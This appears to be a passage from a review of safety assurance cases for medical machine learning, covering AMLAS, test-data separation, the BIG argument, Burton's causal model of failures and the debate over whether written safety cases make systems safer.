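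Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that meeting the data requirements can't guarantee a safe network. Good data only make it possible to build one.

### Why a separate team should hold the test data

AMLAS divides the data into three sets. The developers build the network with the development data and compare versions on internal test data. They never see the third set, the verification data, which the verification team uses only after the developers consider the network ready for release.

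Choosing among versions of a network by testing them on the same patients inflates the chosen version's score. A developer can also undermine a test without running the network on it. Suppose the developers hear that the verification data include 20 scans blurred by eye movement. They could add similar scans to the training data until the network handles that kind of blur and would pass the test. The test would then no longer show how the network copes with problems the developers hadn't heard about, such as a dirty lens. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want to keep even information about the verification data from the developers.

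The separate team should also collect the data, because its aim differs from that of the developers, who look for examples that help the network learn. In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues want an assurance team to collect its own set, deliberately look for rare and difficult cases, and share nothing with the developers until the final model exists.

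A test set with added difficult cases can't also serve as a fair sample of the clinic's patients. Suppose the network misses 10 of 969 randomly chosen urgent patients, few enough to pass the test for a 98% sensitivity target. The team then adds 100 severely short-sighted urgent patients, and the network misses 12 of them. The combined sensitivity is 97.9% (22 misses in 1,069 patients), so the network now appears to fall short. The team should report the two results separately, because the random sample is evidence about the clinic as a whole and the difficult cases show which patients need a specialist's attention.

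How separate the team needs to be depends on how much harm the network could do. For a critical system, Hawkins and colleagues suggest data from different hospitals and possibly testers from a different organisation. The IDx-DR trial came close to this, since an outside company locked the software and a specialist centre graded the images. Such separation doesn't remove labelling errors that both teams inherit from the same hospital's records.

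### From a retinal pattern to a wider method

In the 2020 version of the pattern, Picardi and colleagues replaced the benchmark with safety requirements. The developer now claims that the network satisfies requirements derived from the hazards of the whole system, rather than that it performs as well as clinicians. This addresses the gap about safety if the requirements are right. Picardi and colleagues also added the verification evidence to the list of points that need a confidence argument, bringing the total to six.

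All these confidence arguments have the same form. The developer lists the properties that the data, model or tests should have, describes the work done to achieve each one, and provides evidence that the work succeeded. The evidence can still be weak. In one example, the data should come from all four models of MRI machine used in British hospitals, and the evidence is that the training set contains scans from all four, which would be true even if it had only one scan from each.

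Picardi and Habli noted that clinicians can inspect the retinal system's tissue map but not the reasons for its referral decision. In *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ward and Habli (2020) proposed a separate pattern for interpretability.

By 2025, researchers had applied AMLAS to several real systems. Paterson and colleagues describe applying it to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hardest part was deciding what counted as unsafe treatment and how the system's recommendations could contribute to it.

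Their most relevant example is a system that supports the diagnosis of prostate cancer, which was already in clinical use and in trials. After deployment, its assessors found that the system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard nobody had identified during design. A test of sensitivity per patient would count that result as a success. The original argument had not prevented the problem, but the safety case linked the network's requirements to a list of hazards, so the assessors had a clear place to add the new one and could work out what else had to change.

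Detailed public examples are more useful to other developers than brief descriptions like this one. Picardi and Habli's case for the retinal system is public and detailed, but they wrote it from the published study, so it doesn't show what the developers would have submitted to a regulator. Paterson and colleagues point to a complete AMLAS argument for a satellite system that detects wildfires. It is a good model for the structure, but it doesn't show a hospital how to defend a reference diagnosis.

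*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) fits AMLAS into a larger structure. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The top level is an ethical argument about who benefits from the system and who bears the risk. The second is an argument about the whole system, including its staff and procedures, and the third is an argument about the AI model. AMLAS supplies the third argument for a model with a specific purpose. Developers who adapted their model from a general-purpose one could add an argument about the general-purpose model too.

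The ethical argument covers how risks and benefits are distributed among patients, which a sensitivity target leaves out. If a hospital accepted the earlier 93% network because it shortened the wait for results, Habli and colleagues would require the hospital to justify openly why some patients should bear a risk for the benefit of others. Two hospitals could follow their structure and reach opposite decisions, because it doesn't specify which trade-offs are acceptable.

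Their best evidence that this kind of reasoning can improve a system comes from another sepsis treatment model. Researchers had identified sudden large changes in the dose of a blood-pressure drug as a hazard. The original model recommended such a change in 35% of 2,160 cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. After the researchers penalised large changes during training and altered the model's inputs, the figure fell to 8%. This is a substantial improvement in an important measure, and researchers looking only at an overall performance score might not have sought it. But they compared recommendations on past cases, so the result doesn't show that patients would have done better.

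### Why good evidence may not support the claim

Even a complete set of evidence may not show that a network is safe. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) explains this by tracing how failures happen. A cause, such as a gap in the training data, produces a weakness in the model, called an insufficiency. The weakness does no harm until a particular input, called the triggering condition, exposes it. The model then makes an error, which becomes a system failure if nothing catches it in time.

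The retinal system's trouble with the second scanner fits this account. The network had no training scans from that machine (the cause), so it couldn't interpret the appearance of the machine's scans (the insufficiency). When the segmentation network was given one (the triggering condition), it produced a map with extra layers of retina (the error). The failure was a wrong referral, which a clinician who looked at the map might have prevented.

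A measured failure rate is only as good as the testers' luck or skill in including the triggering conditions. Burton therefore wants four kinds of evidence:

- direct measurements of how often the system fails
- tests of particular weaknesses, such as sensitivity to blur or errors that cluster in one group
- evidence that checks during use catch the errors that remain
- evidence that choices during design, such as the selection of training data, reduce the causes.

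Burton wants developers to measure how well the checks work for each kind of error. Suppose the retinal network misses 3% of urgent patients, 1% because the scan is poor and 2% because the disease is faint. Suppose also that software that rejects poor scans catches 80% of the misses caused by poor scans and none of those caused by faint disease. If the hospital applied the 80% to all misses, it would expect a final miss rate of 0.6%. The actual rate would be 2.2% (0.2% + 2%), which is too high to meet the 98% target.

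Even with all four kinds of evidence, someone has to infer that the system will fail rarely enough in future. Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith" and says the aim is to make it as small as possible. He also thinks neither safety researchers nor machine learning researchers have done enough to shrink it. Safety researchers have described the structure of arguments without giving detailed criteria for the evidence, and machine learning researchers have produced many separate metrics without showing that good scores on them lead to acceptable safety.

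### Whether safety cases make systems safer

Critics doubt that writing the argument down helps much, partly because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A team that has to justify a safety claim to get its product approved has little reason to look hard for evidence against the claim.

Picardi and Habli's retinal case shows how easily contrary evidence can be left out. They claim that the segmentation network's maps don't depend on the scanner, and support this with AUCs of 0.992 and 0.999 for urgent referral on two makes of scanner. But the developers had trained the network on scans from both. The case omits the system's poor results on the second scanner before retraining, and the trial on a third make. A diagram with a place for supporting evidence but no obvious place for contrary evidence may be enough to cause such omissions.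 A commercial motive doesn't explain them, because Picardi and Habli were exploring a method and had no product to sell.

Habli and colleagues acknowledge that a safety case can also turn into mere paperwork, a risk that investigators highlighted after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. They report critics' complaint that there is no robust evidence that safety cases work as a way of regulating, and concede that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, without proof of their value.

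That evidence would be hard to get from accident records. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957, and its offshore oil industry did so after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. Such disasters usually lead to other changes too, so a later fall in accidents wouldn't show what the safety cases had contributed. An experiment would be more practical. Researchers could plant ten flaws in the file for an invented network, such as duplicate patients or a missing scanner, and give half the assessors a structured argument and the other half only the ordinary reports. If the assessors with the argument didn't find more of the flaws, it would be hard to justify the work of writing such arguments.

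Assessors also have no agreed way to turn an argument into a number. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of each of five confidence arguments. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all five are sound is about 77%. It could be as high as 95% if the arguments would all fail together, or as low as 75% if no two would. The assessor would still have to estimate how likely the network is to miss its target when one of the arguments is wrong.

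If an assessor used confidence in the argument as the prior confidence in the conservative Bayesian calculation, raising it from 80% to 90% would reduce the number of urgent cases the network must detect in a row from 154 to 74. A developer could therefore test 80 fewer urgent cases by writing a more convincing argument, and there is no accepted method for telling whether the argument justifies 80% or 90% confidence.

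Supporters of a written case can reply that a hospital accepting a test score alone also assumes that the test patients resemble its own, that the labels are right and that the developers didn't see the test data. A written case at least gives critics specific statements to challenge. For example, the omission of the third scanner is easy to spot because Picardi and Habli stated the claim about scanners clearly.

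They can also point to remedies for bias, most obviously independent review by people who didn't write the case and don't benefit from its approval. The reviewers need the right skills, though. Picardi and Habli warn that developers of new technology often know much more about it than assessors, and question whether regulators are ready to judge machine learning evidence.

Another remedy is for developers to search for evidence that would defeat their claims as part of the work. In research on automated driving, Burton (2019) and four co-authors analysed the internal features of a neural network partly to find evidence against their own confidence argument. A regulator could similarly require developers to list, for each claim, the results that would refute it, where they looked for them, and everything they found. For the claim about scanners, the obvious place to look would be a scanner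 that the developers had left out of training.

These remedies are sensible, but their effect on AI systems is mostly untested. Researchers at York did much of the work on these patterns, including several of the applications. Paterson and colleagues do welcome independent evaluations, such as one on a car's emergency braking system. Until there is better evidence, an argument about data and development is a stronger reason to lower confidence in a network than to raise it. If reviewers find that the training data lack one of a clinic's scanners, the hospital should exclude that scanner from the claim until someone has tested it, even if the overall score is good. The hospital should still require the full number of test patients when reviewers find no problems.
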